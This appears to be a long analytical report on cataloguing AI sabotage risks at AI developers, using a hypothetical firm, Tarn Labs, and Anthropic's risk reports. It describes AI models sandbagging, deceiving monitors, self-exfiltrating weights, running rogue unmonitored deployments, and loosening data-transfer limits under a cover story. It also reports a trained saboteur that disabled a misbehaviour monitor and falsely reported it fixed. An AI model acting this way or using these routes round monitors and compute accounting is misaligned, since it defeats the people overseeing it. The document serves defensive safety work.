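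A program is open to all six kinds of threat, whereas a data store is open only to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. For each kind of threat that an element is open to, the analyst works through a checklist of known examples and writes up the ones that apply.

At Tarn, this would quickly turn up some things the attack tree left out. The store of answers is open to information disclosure, for instance. If the test questions leak into the next model's training data, its scores will mean very little, even though they match the raw results perfectly. Denial of service is another threat, because a committee with a deadline might go ahead without a test that failed to finish.

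STRIDE seems less suited to sabotage that breaks no rule. An agent that does slightly worse safety research than it could has not pretended to be someone else, gained any permissions or changed anything it was not supposed to change. Anthropic's pathway of diffuse sandbagging and much of Greenblatt's cluster of sabotage within an AI's permissions are of this kind. An analyst who relied on STRIDE alone could easily miss both.

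ATT&CK, maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE, is a public catalogue of what attackers have done in real break-ins. It groups *techniques*, the particular things attackers do, under *tactics*, their purposes, such as staying in a system unnoticed or carrying data out. Because it also covers detection, it is most useful for the trace and safeguard fields. An engineer at Tarn could look up the known techniques for altering stored data and check whether the company's logs would reveal each one. However, the entries come mainly from attacks by people, and only from attacks that somebody noticed. ATT&CK is likely to have fewer entries that apply to an agent that starts with a valid login and has a legitimate reason to edit the scoring program.

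The threats people find depend on the method they use. Scandariato and colleagues mention an experiment with 63 students in which Opdahl and Sindre compared attack trees with *misuse cases*, short stories about how somebody could abuse a feature. The students seemed to find more threats with attack trees, though the experimenters did not check whether the threats were correct. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) reports an industrial case study comparing a technique that considers risk first with one that leaves it until last. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early.

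It seems better to start a sabotage catalogue by considering risk, because a few entries may account for most of the danger. But low-priority entries matter more here than in ordinary security, because each act of diffuse sabotage may look unimportant on its own.

### How much people miss

Scandariato and colleagues also measured how complete the results of STRIDE are. They call their work a descriptive study rather than a controlled experiment because it was not designed to compare methods or conditions, but they ran it under laboratory conditions as part of a university course. Over three years, 57 master's students in 14 teams looked for threats to a system for publishing digital newspapers. The students had about 50 pages of documentation, in-depth lectures on STRIDE, a four-hour lab session and around ten days to finish the work at home.

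Two security experts decided which threats in the STRIDE checklists applied to the system, and then marked the teams' reports. In the first two years, the average team reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 incorrect ones, and overlooked 38.7. *Precision*, the share of reported threats that were correct, averaged 0.81. *Recall*, the share of applicable threats that a team found, averaged 0.36. In the third year, the system already had some security controls, and precision and recall were slightly lower, at 0.76 and 0.31.

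Results varied widely between teams. One found 53 threats, missed two and reported 15 that were wrong, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more threats, but those that rated the search as harder tended to find more (a correlation of 0.81). The students generally did not realise how much they had missed, so people's confidence in a list they wrote may be a poor guide to how complete it is. The same caution applies to Anthropic's low estimate of the risk from unlisted pathways.

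The teams omitted the most threats in two categories, information disclosure and denial of service. The researchers looked in those categories for particular threats that the teams kept forgetting and found none. They had the impression that the number of threats had overwhelmed the students. If different teams miss different threats, combining their lists should fill many of the gaps.

A checklist plausibly helps most with what people take for granted. Before the four teams in the third year used STRIDE, their instructors had asked them to specify how the newspaper system should confirm its users' identities. All four just assumed that it would. After the analysis, they proposed time limits on sessions, hard-to-guess passwords and monitoring for suspicious logins. Four teams are too few to prove anything, but a company's own engineers also take a lot for granted about systems that they use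 every day.

The figure of 0.36 can't be applied directly to lists of AI sabotage, because the students were beginners and all analysed versions of one medium-sized system. The experts also counted only threats that appeared in the STRIDE checklists, so a danger missing from the checklists could not count as found or overlooked. The students' recall might have been even lower against a list of everything that could go wrong.

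Researchers who study AI sabotage know far more about their subject than the students did about newspapers, but they do not have the 50 pages of documentation. Whether a threat applies often depends on details of the system. For example, some threats in the STRIDE checklists matter only if a connection is encrypted. Outsiders who do not know such details may include threats that do not apply or leave out threats that do, so their precision and recall are both likely to be lower.

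The work is also slow. The students in the first two years identified an average of 1.8 correct threats per hour, not counting the time to write them up. The researchers calculated that, at that rate, a single analyst who examined every element separately would need up to 26 working days for the largest diagram from those two years, which had 26 elements. An AI developer's infrastructure is much larger. If the company gave the job to its AI agents, a possible saboteur would be helping to write the list.

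### How often two searches find the same flaw

Nobody knows how much insiders' list of sabotage opportunities at a company would overlap with outsiders' list. The closest thing to a measurement comes from people who search real software for security flaws.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined records of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of them serious, in two web browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. Of these flaws, 12.7 per cent had been reported by more than one party, with rates ranging from 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL to 21.9 per cent for Android. One of the parties could be the software's own maker, so some of these cases are matches between an insider and an outsider.

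The true rates are probably higher. Once a fix is public, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so the records only cover the period before the fix. They also miss some finders from that period. Two groups independently found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. A smaller problem could make the recorded rates too high. Some of the finders may not be independent, because when a well-known researcher finds flaws in a program, others start looking there.

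Ablon and Bogart (2017) found a much lower rate in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report. Their data covered more than 200 *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a flaw, and came from a private group that had kept them secret. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed 5.76 per cent of the flaws the group was still relying on. The figure was 0.87 per cent for a typical 90 days and about 40 per cent over the full 14 years, so the overlap depends heavily on how long other people have to search.

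Herr and colleagues disagreed that the yearly rate could be as low as 6 per cent. They pointed out that RAND had usable dates for only about 127 flaws and had not published its data. They also acknowledged that they had checked whether any two parties had reported the same flaw, while RAND had checked whether the public had found flaws that one skilled group already knew about. Ablon and Bogart thought their low rate might arise because private and public searchers look for different flaws and use different techniques. They added that even a deeply buried flaw may be found repeatedly if everybody searches in the same way.

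A large overlap between searchers' findings can mean that the flaws are easy to find, that there are few of them, or that the searchers think alike. The last explanation is hard to rule out for the published pathway lists because their authors were in close contact.

These percentages suggest that people can agree about the general dangers and still find different specific ones. Browser specialists would mostly agree on what kinds of flaw to worry about, yet they rarely report the same flaw. The percentages do not estimate how much of an AI developer's list outsiders could guess. The outsiders who searched Chrome, Firefox and OpenSSL could read the source code, which people outside an AI company usually cannot do with its internal systems.

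Overlap may also depend on severity. Bugcrowd, a company that helps firms pay people to report flaws, gave Herr and colleagues figures showing that the most severe flaws had duplicate reports 16.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.1 and 25.8 per cent for the next two levels. If sabotage opportunities follow the same pattern, two lists will overlap less on the worst entries, where overlap would be most useful.

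### Estimating what both lists lack

A company with two lists can use the overlap between them to estimate how many opportunities neither list contains. The method is *capture-recapture*, which biologists developed for counting animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back in the lake and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish. The method has also been used in software inspection, where people read through a design or program looking for faults. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates its introduction there to 1992.

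The estimated total is N = n1 × n2 / m, where n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of entries that appear on both.

Suppose outsiders list 40 opportunities at Tarn Labs and insiders list 60, with 20 on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 60 / 20 = 120. Together the lists contain 40 + 60 − 20 = 80 different opportunities, so about 40 are still missing. The overlap also gives an estimate of the share each team found. The outsiders found 20 of the insiders' 60, which is a third, and if that is typical, their 40 entries are a third of the total. By the same reasoning, the insiders found half of the total, because they found 20 of the outsiders' 40.

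This estimate assumes that one team finding an opportunity doesn't make the other team more likely to find it, and that all opportunities are about equally easy to find. The second assumption is almost certainly false for sabotage. Some opportunities are obvious to anyone who knows how models are trained, while others depend on a setting that few people know about. Both teams find the obvious ones, so the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low.

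In the table below, Tarn actually has 225 opportunities, of which 25 are easy to find and 200 are hard. Each team finds 80 per cent of the easy ones. The outsiders find 10 per cent of the hard ones, and the insiders find 20 per cent.

| | Actual number | Outsiders find | Insiders find | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 25 |
| Hard | 200 | 20 | 40 | 4 | 200 |
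| All in one calculation | 225 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 120 |

The two lists are as long as before and have the same overlap, so the formula again gives 120. But the lists miss 145 opportunities, not 40, and all but one of those are hard to find.

Tarn can partly correct the error by doing the calculation separately for the easy and the hard opportunities in the table. This gives estimates of 25 and 200, which add up to the right answer. In practice, somebody would have to decide which entries are hard, and the estimate for those depends on just four entries that appear on both lists. By chance, the teams could have shared three hard entries, which would make the estimate 267, or five, which would make it 160. No version of the formula accounts for a system that neither team knows about. If Tarn had another 50 opportunities in a forgotten test cluster, the lists and the estimate would stay the same.

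Estimates can also be too high. If the insiders concentrate on the company's settings and the outsiders on its published research, they may have few entries in common because they searched in different places. Copying makes estimates too low. Outsiders who have read the company's risk report before writing their list will share more entries with the insiders, and the combined list will look more complete than it is.

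Software researchers have run into these problems repeatedly. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, note that software work does not fully meet the method's assumptions, so the method underestimates the remaining faults. They proposed correcting the estimate with a factor based on experience, and found that this helped. But a company compiling its first sabotage catalogue has no such experience. According to *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models*, the method is also known to produce occasional estimates that are extremely low or high, which makes it hard to know whether to trust a particular one.

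In their review, Ahrefors and colleagues report that most of the studies evaluating the method recommend a version called Mh-JK. It allows for some faults being easier to find than others, which is the main difficulty with sabotage. They also conclude that the field needs more experience using the method in practice. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* notes that few studies have compared the predicted number of remaining defects with the actual number.

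One can also extrapolate from other software, which doesn't require a second list. In *Estimating Software Vulnerability Counts in the Context of Cyber Risk Assessments*, Llansó and McNeil combined data from several sources to estimate what proportion of a system's flaws are still latent. But outsiders have no comparable records for AI developers' internal systems.

It is unclear whether anyone has applied capture-recapture to an AI developer. A company that wanted to try would need the outsiders to finish their list before seeing the insiders' list, and it should probably treat the result as a minimum. It would also have to decide what counts as the same entry, which is hard. Even for ordinary software flaws, Herr and colleagues had to lower their figures for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points after rechecking the duplicates. With sabotage, the outsiders may write that agents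 could alter the training data, while the insiders name nine folders where agents could do it. That might be one match, nine or none. At Tarn, counting 15 matches instead of 20 would raise the estimated total from 120 to 160, and counting 25 would lower it to 96.

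## Keeping weights secure and deployments monitored

Two security invariants matter more than most at an AI developer. Model weights must stay on machines the company has approved, and the company must know about and monitor every running copy of a model. Self-exfiltration would violate the first invariant, and a rogue internal deployment, Greenblatt's top threat, would violate the second. Outsiders have published detailed lists of ways to steal weights, but there seems to be no comparable list of ways to run unmonitored copies.

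### What protects the weights

The best-known list is in a 2024 RAND Corporation report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It contains 38 distinct *attack vectors*, or ways to steal weights, and estimates how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded government operations. The report also defines five security levels and suggests provisional benchmarks for them, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* adds that the vectors fall into nine categories, such as running unauthorised code and compromising existing login credentials. The list describes methods of attack, so a company still has to work out which of its own machines and accounts each one threatens.

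According to SecurityWeek, RAND mainly recommends strict control of access to the weights, with extra hardening to stop anyone from copying them out. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten of the company's own controls, most of which serve one of four purposes.

One way to protect weights is to limit the number of copies, because each copy must be guarded. Anthropic's cloud settings prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. But a developer can't keep only a handful of copies, because every group of machines that runs a model needs its weights. Anthropic sells its main models through three cloud companies as well as directly, so copies presumably sit in several companies' data centres. An unapproved copy should show up in the storage records.

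Developers can also limit access to the weights. At Anthropic, a second employee must approve any request to access them. People with powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and the system rejects even valid credentials if the request comes from an unapproved part of the network. The people who administer accounts can change these rules, and the access log should record who used the accounts.

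The company also limits how much data can leave its network, which works because weights are very large. Suppose the weights at Tarn Labs take up two terabytes, and the network lets only ten gigabytes a day leave the cluster where they are stored. Copying them out would take 200 days, and the network log would show the traffic each day.

The last is to review security code, on which all the other protections depend. People at Anthropic review code before it enters the shared repositories. A Claude model also checks whether each change matches its description, though it cannot block the change. Where appropriate, automatic tests check that new infrastructure code preserves security invariants. For example, if two machines are not supposed to exchange data, a test confirms that they can't.

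Anthropic says these controls should stop most attackers who do not work for a government, and "unsophisticated insiders". It defines a *sophisticated insider* as someone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access to them. An agent that maintains the software for running a model would seem to fit that description, so Anthropic does not promise that the published controls will stop the agents best placed to cause harm. In February, Anthropic expected that Opus 4.6 would not get higher permissions than a single employee without further safeguards. By April, it acknowledged that it occasionally gave Mythos Preview "relatively sensitive internal access".

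### Weakening the protection without stealing anything

An agent doing security engineering can weaken these protections without accessing the weights. Suppose one of Tarn's agents raises the limit on outgoing data from ten gigabytes a day to 200, and explains that a new backup system needs the capacity. The backup system may really exist, and nothing has been stolen yet. But a thief or a misaligned model could now copy the weights out in ten days, 20 times faster than before.

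This fits Anthropic's code backdoor pathway, which the company thinks would take few actions but a lot of skill. In both February and April it rated three things as moderate protection: the model's lack of inclination to insert backdoors, monitoring, and ordinary security tools such as limits on network traffic. It pointed out that security code gets more consistent review than early research code. In April it also said that if Mythos Preview inserted a vulnerability, the most likely reason would be to get around an obstacle in another task. A catalogue entry should therefore cover any change that loosens the limit, whatever the agent's reason.

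Tarn could protect the limit with an automatic test that fails whenever more than ten gigabytes a day can leave. The test is only useful if the agent that edits the limit cannot edit the test. If Tarn decides it needs a higher limit, a person should approve the new figure and record when it expires, since temporary exceptions are easy to forget.

An agent can also weaken security by failing to report a hole it notices, which leaves no trace in any repository. Anthropic increasingly uses Mythos Preview to look for holes in its *sandboxes*, the sealed-off environments where models run during training and testing. The company expects this to make escapes harder, as long as the model does not consistently sandbag when it searches. Anthropic could plant known faults and count how many the agent reports, but the agent might recognise them.

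Limits on outgoing data do much less to protect research secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the earlier framework to the techniques and know-how used to improve AI systems. These are spread over code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a short conversation can be enough to give one away. The report lists 44 attack vectors, more than the earlier framework but again in nine categories, and defines its own five security levels. RAND nevertheless considers the problem tractable, and thinks most leading developers may already have many of the protections that the lower levels require. Weights are unusually easy to describe as an asset in a sabotage catalogue because an analyst can ask where every copy is, which isn't a meaningful question for an idea.

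Outsiders therefore know what to protect, the main types of attack and, from Anthropic's own account, the main controls. They do not know how many copies of the weights exist, which automatic accounts can read them, what the limit on outgoing data is, who is exempt from it, or which invariants have a test. The description of the second-employee rule, for instance, has a redaction that Anthropic attributes to public safety. The missing details determine whether Tarn has one way to raise the limit or 30.

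### Tracked jobs and monitored jobs

A company can keep its weights on approved machines and still not know what those machines are doing. A job is *tracked* if the company can say who is responsible for it, what it is for, which model it runs and which chips it uses. It is *monitored* if a person or program checks what the model does. A job can be tracked without being monitored. For example, Anthropic offers versions of Claude to the American government in secure clouds run by Amazon, a known and authorised deployment, but said in February that it did not monitor how they were used. A rogue internal deployment is neither tracked nor monitored.

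Anthropic describes two forms of rogue deployment. A model could run a complete copy of itself on its own chips, or it could gain specially privileged access to a copy that is already running. The second form needs no extra chips, so a company that only counted its chips would miss it.

Several checks help distinguish tracked jobs from untracked ones. The simplest is *job ownership*, in which every job has a named person who periodically confirms that it is still theirs and still does what they think it does. An automatic account cannot be the final owner, because nobody would be answerable for it. *Compute accounting* compares the computing time the chips supplied with the time known jobs used. Network logs record which machines exchange data, including when one loads a set of weights, and a separate log records who sends requests to running models.

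These records need to come from different sources. If agents maintain the job scheduler, its list of jobs is weak evidence of what those agents are running. Readings from the chips or the power supply are better evidence if those agents cannot edit them. If Tarn rents its chips, the cloud company's bill gives a total for chip use that no agent at Tarn can change.

### From a few chips to a quarter of the cluster

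Larger untracked jobs are easier to detect. Suppose Tarn has 20,000 chips, which supply 480,000 chip-hours a day. Known jobs use 456,000 of these on average. The other 24,000 are idle time, repairs and failed starts, and this figure typically varies by about 2,400 from day to day.

| Untracked use | Share of Tarn's chips | Chip-hours per day | Most useful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged access to a running model | None of its own | 0 | Log of requests, matched to accounts |
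| A job on 16 chips | 0.08% | 384 | Job ownership, and network logs of weights loading |
| A job on 400 chips | 2% | 9,600 | Compute accounting |
| A job on 5,000 chips | 25% | 120,000 | Compute accounting, and delays to everyone else's jobs |

The job on 400 chips adds four times the usual variation to the unexplained total, so Tarn should notice it within a day or so. The job on 16 chips adds less than a sixth of the usual variation. Averaging over 100 days would reduce the variation to about 240 chip-hours if the days are independent, but a gap of 384 chip-hours could still easily be chance. Tarn would do better to look for weights loading onto machines with no registered job. Starting a copy means moving up to two terabytes across the internal network, which is conspicuous even if the copy uses few chips.

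Compute totals still add up when unauthorised work runs inside a job that has an owner, so compute accounting cannot replace checks on what each job does.

Small deployments are less dangerous in that they can do less work, but 16 chips could be enough for a model to plan without supervision or to do one decisive thing with the access it has. Greenblatt's scenario of an AI with a quarter of the computing power is much worse but also much easier to notice. Between these sizes, the worrying deployments are those just too small for a company's accounting to detect. That threshold depends on how much computing time normally goes unexplained at the company, which an outsider has no way to find out.

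Monitoring can also fail without anybody deciding to switch it off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a safeguard that did not run on one type of traffic for eleven months. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an agent that worked on a sensitive cluster for an employee whose AI use was not logged. In February, Anthropic's automatic monitor examined at least 10 per cent of the code edits and commands that its coding agent produced for more than 90 per cent of employees. That is a high rate for catching a model that misbehaves often, but Anthropic acknowledged that its monitors did not cover every internal use.

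Monitoring coverage matters because tests before deployment do not reveal everything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before letting its agents work more widely inside the company. The most concerning behaviour appeared only after the review, during internal use that Anthropic was monitoring. An unmonitored copy could have behaved the same way without anyone finding out.

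### How strong Anthropic thinks its protections are

Anthropic rates each factor that reduces a pathway's danger as strong, moderate or weak. These factors include safeguards and the model's own limits and inclinations. Neither pathway has any factor rated strong in the February or April reports.

| Pathway | Mitigating factor | February 2026, Opus 4.6 | April 2026, Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
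| Self-exfiltration | The model is unlikely to try | Moderate | Moderate |
| Self-exfiltration | Monitoring of internal use | Moderate | Weak |
| Self-exfiltration | An escaped copy could do limited harm | Moderate | Moderate |
| Self-exfiltration | Security on the weights | Weak | Weak |
| Self-exfiltration | The model would struggle to fund and run itself | Weak | Not listed |
| Rogue internal deployment | The model is unlikely to start one | Moderate | Weak |
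| Rogue internal deployment | The model is unlikely to use one for harm | Not listed | Moderate |
| Rogue internal deployment | Monitoring and related safeguards | Weak | Weak |
| Rogue internal deployment | Staff would notice unusual use of computing power | Weak | Weak |

Anthropic rates security on the weights as weak despite the ten controls. In April it widened this factor to include sandboxes and programs that block risky actions, and still called it weak. This is probably because the company built most of these controls to stop thieves from outside, and the model is already inside its systems.

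Anthropic was less confident in February than in the pilot that monitoring would protect against self-exfiltration, and its confidence fell again in April. In February it thought a model that tried to escape would fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. In April it said only that the model "would not necessarily succeed on its first attempt". The monitors had improved since February, but the model had apparently improved faster.

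The ratings for rogue internal deployment are more worrying. In both reports, the only factor rated moderate is a judgement about what the model would want to do, and every safeguard outside the model is rated weak. A disloyal employee who wanted to run an unmonitored copy would face only the weak safeguards, and perhaps not all of them. In April, Anthropic also became less sure that the model would not start a rogue deployment itself, given Mythos Preview's tendency to work around obstacles.

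Anthropic argues informally that its employees would notice unusual use of computing power. It says that chips are extremely valuable, that many employees could come across unwanted use of them in their work, and that a moderate number could come across large volumes of privileged requests. The argument is plausible for 5,000 missing chips, but much less so for 16. It also relies on people happening to notice, rather than on a daily comparison of totals that someone must explain. Anthropic may make such comparisons, but it does not list them as a safeguard.

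The two pathways can also combine. In February Anthropic did not expect the most likely kinds of rogue deployment to make theft much easier. In April it gave copying the weights out as an example of the main remaining risk from a rogue deployment, because the damage could be done before anyone reacted. A catalogue should link such entries so that anyone who fixes one can see which others depended on it.

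In its August report, Anthropic argued that it would catch either kind of breach and limit the damage. The blogger thezvi accepts that a rogue deployment, as Anthropic defines it, would probably be discovered. He is not convinced that the company can reliably stop future self-exfiltration. He also rejects the argument that an escape would do limited harm, and sees no reason to presume that the result of Model 2 getting out "would not be quite bad".

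He seems right that the argument about limited harm is getting weaker. It depends partly on an escaped model being unable to earn money, find computers and avoid shutdown, and in April Anthropic stopped listing that inability as a separate factor. The company still thought then that keeping such an operation going would be near or beyond Mythos Preview's limits, but that assessment covers only one model and will need checking again for each new one.

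Anthropic plans what it calls "eyes on everything", according to thezvi. It would collect the logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people and models. This would help with most of the records in Tarn's table. But corrupting the central store could hide everything else, so the store would need its own entry and a record of who can delete from it. thezvi thinks the company is not close to finishing.

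### How much infrastructure code AI will write

All of these records come from software, and AI agents may soon write much of it. Shlegeris argues in Redwood Research's essay on infrastructure that if agents build the cluster as well as use it, they write the programs that are supposed to enforce their own permissions.

He gives four reasons why companies might let them build it. The main one is that computing power will become scarce relative to workers. He borrows a scenario for March 2027 in which a company has seven times as much computing power as in mid-2025, and 200,000 AI coders that each think 30 times as fast as a person. That equals six million human coders, perhaps 10,000 times as many as before, so the computing power per coder falls to roughly a thousandth of what it was. Shlegeris calls these numbers sloppy, but the trend toward less computing power per coder is clear enough.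 Researchers today often waste computing power to save themselves time, for example by rebuilding a clean software environment for each job. Agents would have good reason to stop doing that and share machines. They could then learn things from each other's use of memory or chips, and preventing this usually means giving up some of the efficiency that sharing was meant to gain.

New hardware is another reason to rewrite infrastructure. Some recent network equipment runs programs written by its customers, and those programs can be critical to security. Agents might also make existing infrastructure faster, although Shlegeris guesses that most of the gains in training will come from code that is not critical to security. A company might also rewrite its infrastructure for security, because it fears that rivals know about flaws in standard software, or because it is rebuilding its data centres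 in a hurry and can no longer rely on a cloud provider.

A catalogue gets much longer if the company lets agents build its infrastructure. Suppose Tarn has five invariants about weights and deployments, and each relies on the scheduler, the operating system and the network equipment. If agents are only users, the analyst has to ask how somebody with a user's permissions could break each of the five. If agents also write the code for all three components, the analyst has to examine how each component could fail to uphold each invariant, which adds 15 cases. Each case may contain several sabotage opportunities, and the analyst has to examine them again whenever the code is rewritten. The agents may also be writing the records that would expose a breach.

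Some sabotage opportunities would remain even if agents were kept out of infrastructure work. Shlegeris points out that an agent with access to the weights might be able to start a rogue deployment without breaking any rule that a cloud company enforces on its customers. The cloud company is responsible for keeping customers separate from each other, and has no reason to care which of a developer's jobs are authorised.

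Public documents give some idea of where a company stands. Anthropic's February report lists security and model training among the areas where it widely used Opus 4.6, so its agents were already doing some work near these systems. It also says that people reviewed the large majority of nontrivial infrastructure code. Outsiders cannot tell from the report whether agents could change the scheduler, how carefully people read those changes, or whether the team that reconciles the chip-hours uses a log that the agents wrote.

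## Keeping evaluations and safety research honest

The checks on weights and chips look for agents doing things they have no permission to do. But an agent that maintains safety tests or runs safety experiments can do harm within its permissions by doing the job badly. Evaluations are easier to protect than research because a test result passes through a few known places before anyone uses it to make a decision.

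### From the test set to the decision

Tarn's catalogue entry for evaluation scores required the reported score to match the raw results. That requirement covers only part of the process from the test questions to the committee's decision.

| Link | What must stay true | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | The training data contain no test question and no close copy of one | Staff who prepare the training data, using a search that the test's authors did not write |
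| Runner | It tests the version the company will use, with the same tools, in a sealed environment, and the model behaves as it would at work | An engineer outside the evaluation team, who compares weights, settings and behaviour with those in real use |
| Grader | It applies the approved marking rule, whichever model gave the answer | People who re-mark a random sample without seeing the original marks |
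| Summary | It includes the worst findings as well as the averages | Somebody who reads the most suspicious transcripts in full |
| Decision | The committee has the results before it decides, and they concern the model it is approving | An outside reviewer who can see the dates and the committee's papers |

Public tests often contain *canary strings*, distinctive text that lets a developer find the test files and exclude them from training. Anthropic filters its training data this way, and said in April that it had built no close copies of its alignment tests for training. But a model can also overfit to a test it has never seen if staff keep adjusting its training until the results look good. Anthropic therefore does not train directly against its audits or monitors. When an audit reveals a problem, staff build a small separate test that reproduces it, try remedies on that test, and draw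 the training data for the remedy from a source separate from both the audit and the test.

Rules like these can fail by accident. Much of Anthropic's evidence about a model comes from its *reasoning text*, which the model writes before it acts. This evidence is better if training has never rewarded the model for making its reasoning look good. In a February report, Anthropic wrote that it did not train models in ways that would directly encourage this. In April it disclosed that a technical error had exposed the reasoning text to reward programs in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes, and that the same error had affected Opus 4.6. The company does not know whether this changed how Mythos Preview reasons. Nothing suggests sabotage, but readers of the February report would have relied on a safeguard that had partly failed.

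Evaluations have to account for models that recognise a test and behave better because of it. Anthropic mainly does this by monitoring its own staff's real use of a model before release. It also ran tests while suppressing the internal signals that track whether the model thinks it is being tested. Some misbehaviour became modestly more common, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic did not use this technique in its most realistic tests, which gave the model real tools and sometimes copies of Anthropic's own code. An environment can also be less isolated than people assume. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a misconfigured third-party environment let Claude models onto the internet.

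Claude models grade many of the tests that Anthropic gives to Claude, so a grader could in principle deliberately overlook misbehaviour by the model it is grading. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts to check for this. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by methods that do not depend on the grader's scores, such as random sampling, and found few important problems that the grader had missed. If a grader wrongly passes 2 per cent of all answers, a random sample of 150 has about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one of them. But in February, staff had read only a small handful of transcripts from one of the main tests of covert behaviour.

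A sound result can also come too late. Anthropic has acknowledged it was "not aware of the level of risk" from Mythos Preview when it first deployed the model internally. Some decisions depend mostly on people's opinions. Most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Reviewers can't check an opinion by recalculating it, so a catalogue entry for that decision should record who chose the 16 employees and what those employees had seen the model do.

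All five links can hold while the model sandbags. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely for its tests of covert ability, partly because scores on some of them have risen gradually across models. A model that was holding back would have to aim for a score that fit the trend, and its reasoning would probably show some sign of this. But Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 on two other covert-ability tests, which surprised Anthropic. In one transcript from a different test, Mythos Preview had several suspiciously good answers and deliberately submitted a weaker one to attract less attention. Staff could see this, which supports Anthropic's argument about visible signs, but the transcript also shows that the model sometimes considers how its results will look.

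### Whether a model could hide from its own assessment

In February, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding dangerous goals from its *alignment assessment*, the tests and monitoring that look for such goals. Anthropic reasoned that a single slip in thousands of transcripts could expose a hidden goal. Opus 4.6 made many ordinary mistakes, such as getting dates wrong, ignoring tools it had and accidentally deleting files, even in coding work, where Anthropic had trained it heavily to perform well. The company saw no plausible way for such a model to be almost perfectly careful about hiding a goal.

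Anthropic also tested concealment using SHADE-Arena, where a model must complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main one. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18 per cent of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning, a rate Anthropic considered far too low for a model to keep a real hidden goal secret. In another experiment, staff replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, which should have destroyed any information stored in the exact wording. The model's performance did not suffer. Researchers who study models' internal workings also spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation.

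Anthropic acknowledges many limits. SHADE-Arena has no human scores for comparison and no clear threshold for concern, and the model might have done better with more targeted preparation. Anthropic did not trust its results from a second test, of whether a model could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it. Both tests assume constant monitoring, which is not true of all real use. The argument also works best for a model that has the same bad goal in every situation. A model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances has nothing to hide during a test, because it is behaving well at the time.

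The case was weaker by April. When Mythos Preview wrote long reasoning in SHADE-Arena, it completed the side task undetected about 3.8 per cent of the time, which earlier models had almost never done. Anthropic still considered the rate low, but it could no longer say that long reasoning always led to detection.

### The audit of three trained saboteurs

Researchers can also test an assessment by training models to misbehave and seeing whether it catches them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal code. Two were benign. The other three had learned to sabotage Anthropic by training on the work of a model instructed to do so. The instructions called for as much damage as possible in one case and for subtlety in the other two. One of the two subtle saboteurs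 had also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic because of the company's conduct.

The audit was a lighter version of the one Anthropic runs before releasing a model. An automated auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who has a similar role in the real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to harm the company above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for the benign models. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitors AI for misbehaviour. It removed the program's ability to detect anything and reported that the problem was fixed.

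Without Bowman, the audit would have caught only one of the three models. The auditing agent's notes on individual transcripts almost always recorded the sabotage, but its overall summaries did not flag the two subtler models, and those models' average scores were no worse than the benign models' scores. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts that scored highest for misbehaviour or for merely bizarre behaviour. The failure therefore occurred in the summary, after the runner and the grader had worked correctly.

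The benign models made the task harder than a real audit would be, because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released version of Sonnet 4.5. One gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. If the saboteurs had been compared with the released version, the automated scores alone would have been enough to identify all three.

In other respects this was an easy case. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, and each sometimes did things that could not be honest mistakes. They sometimes stated their aims in their reasoning, and they sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice. A model that only did slightly poor work would leave no single incriminating transcript. An auditor would have to compare its average performance with what it ought to achieve, and Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their auditing agents do this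 effectively. The experiment was also small, with five models and one auditor, who was one of the paper's authors.

Other exercises of this kind support the same distinction. In one, an automated auditor identified seven of ten oddly behaving models without human help. One of the three it missed sandbagged research passively, in a way that resembled ordinary weakness. In April, Anthropic reported that its audit had missed a model trained to put flaws into code only under conditions the audit did not reproduce. The company's monitoring did detect the behaviour, so a catalogue should list audits and monitoring as separate safeguards.

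### Why a planted flaw looks like a mistake

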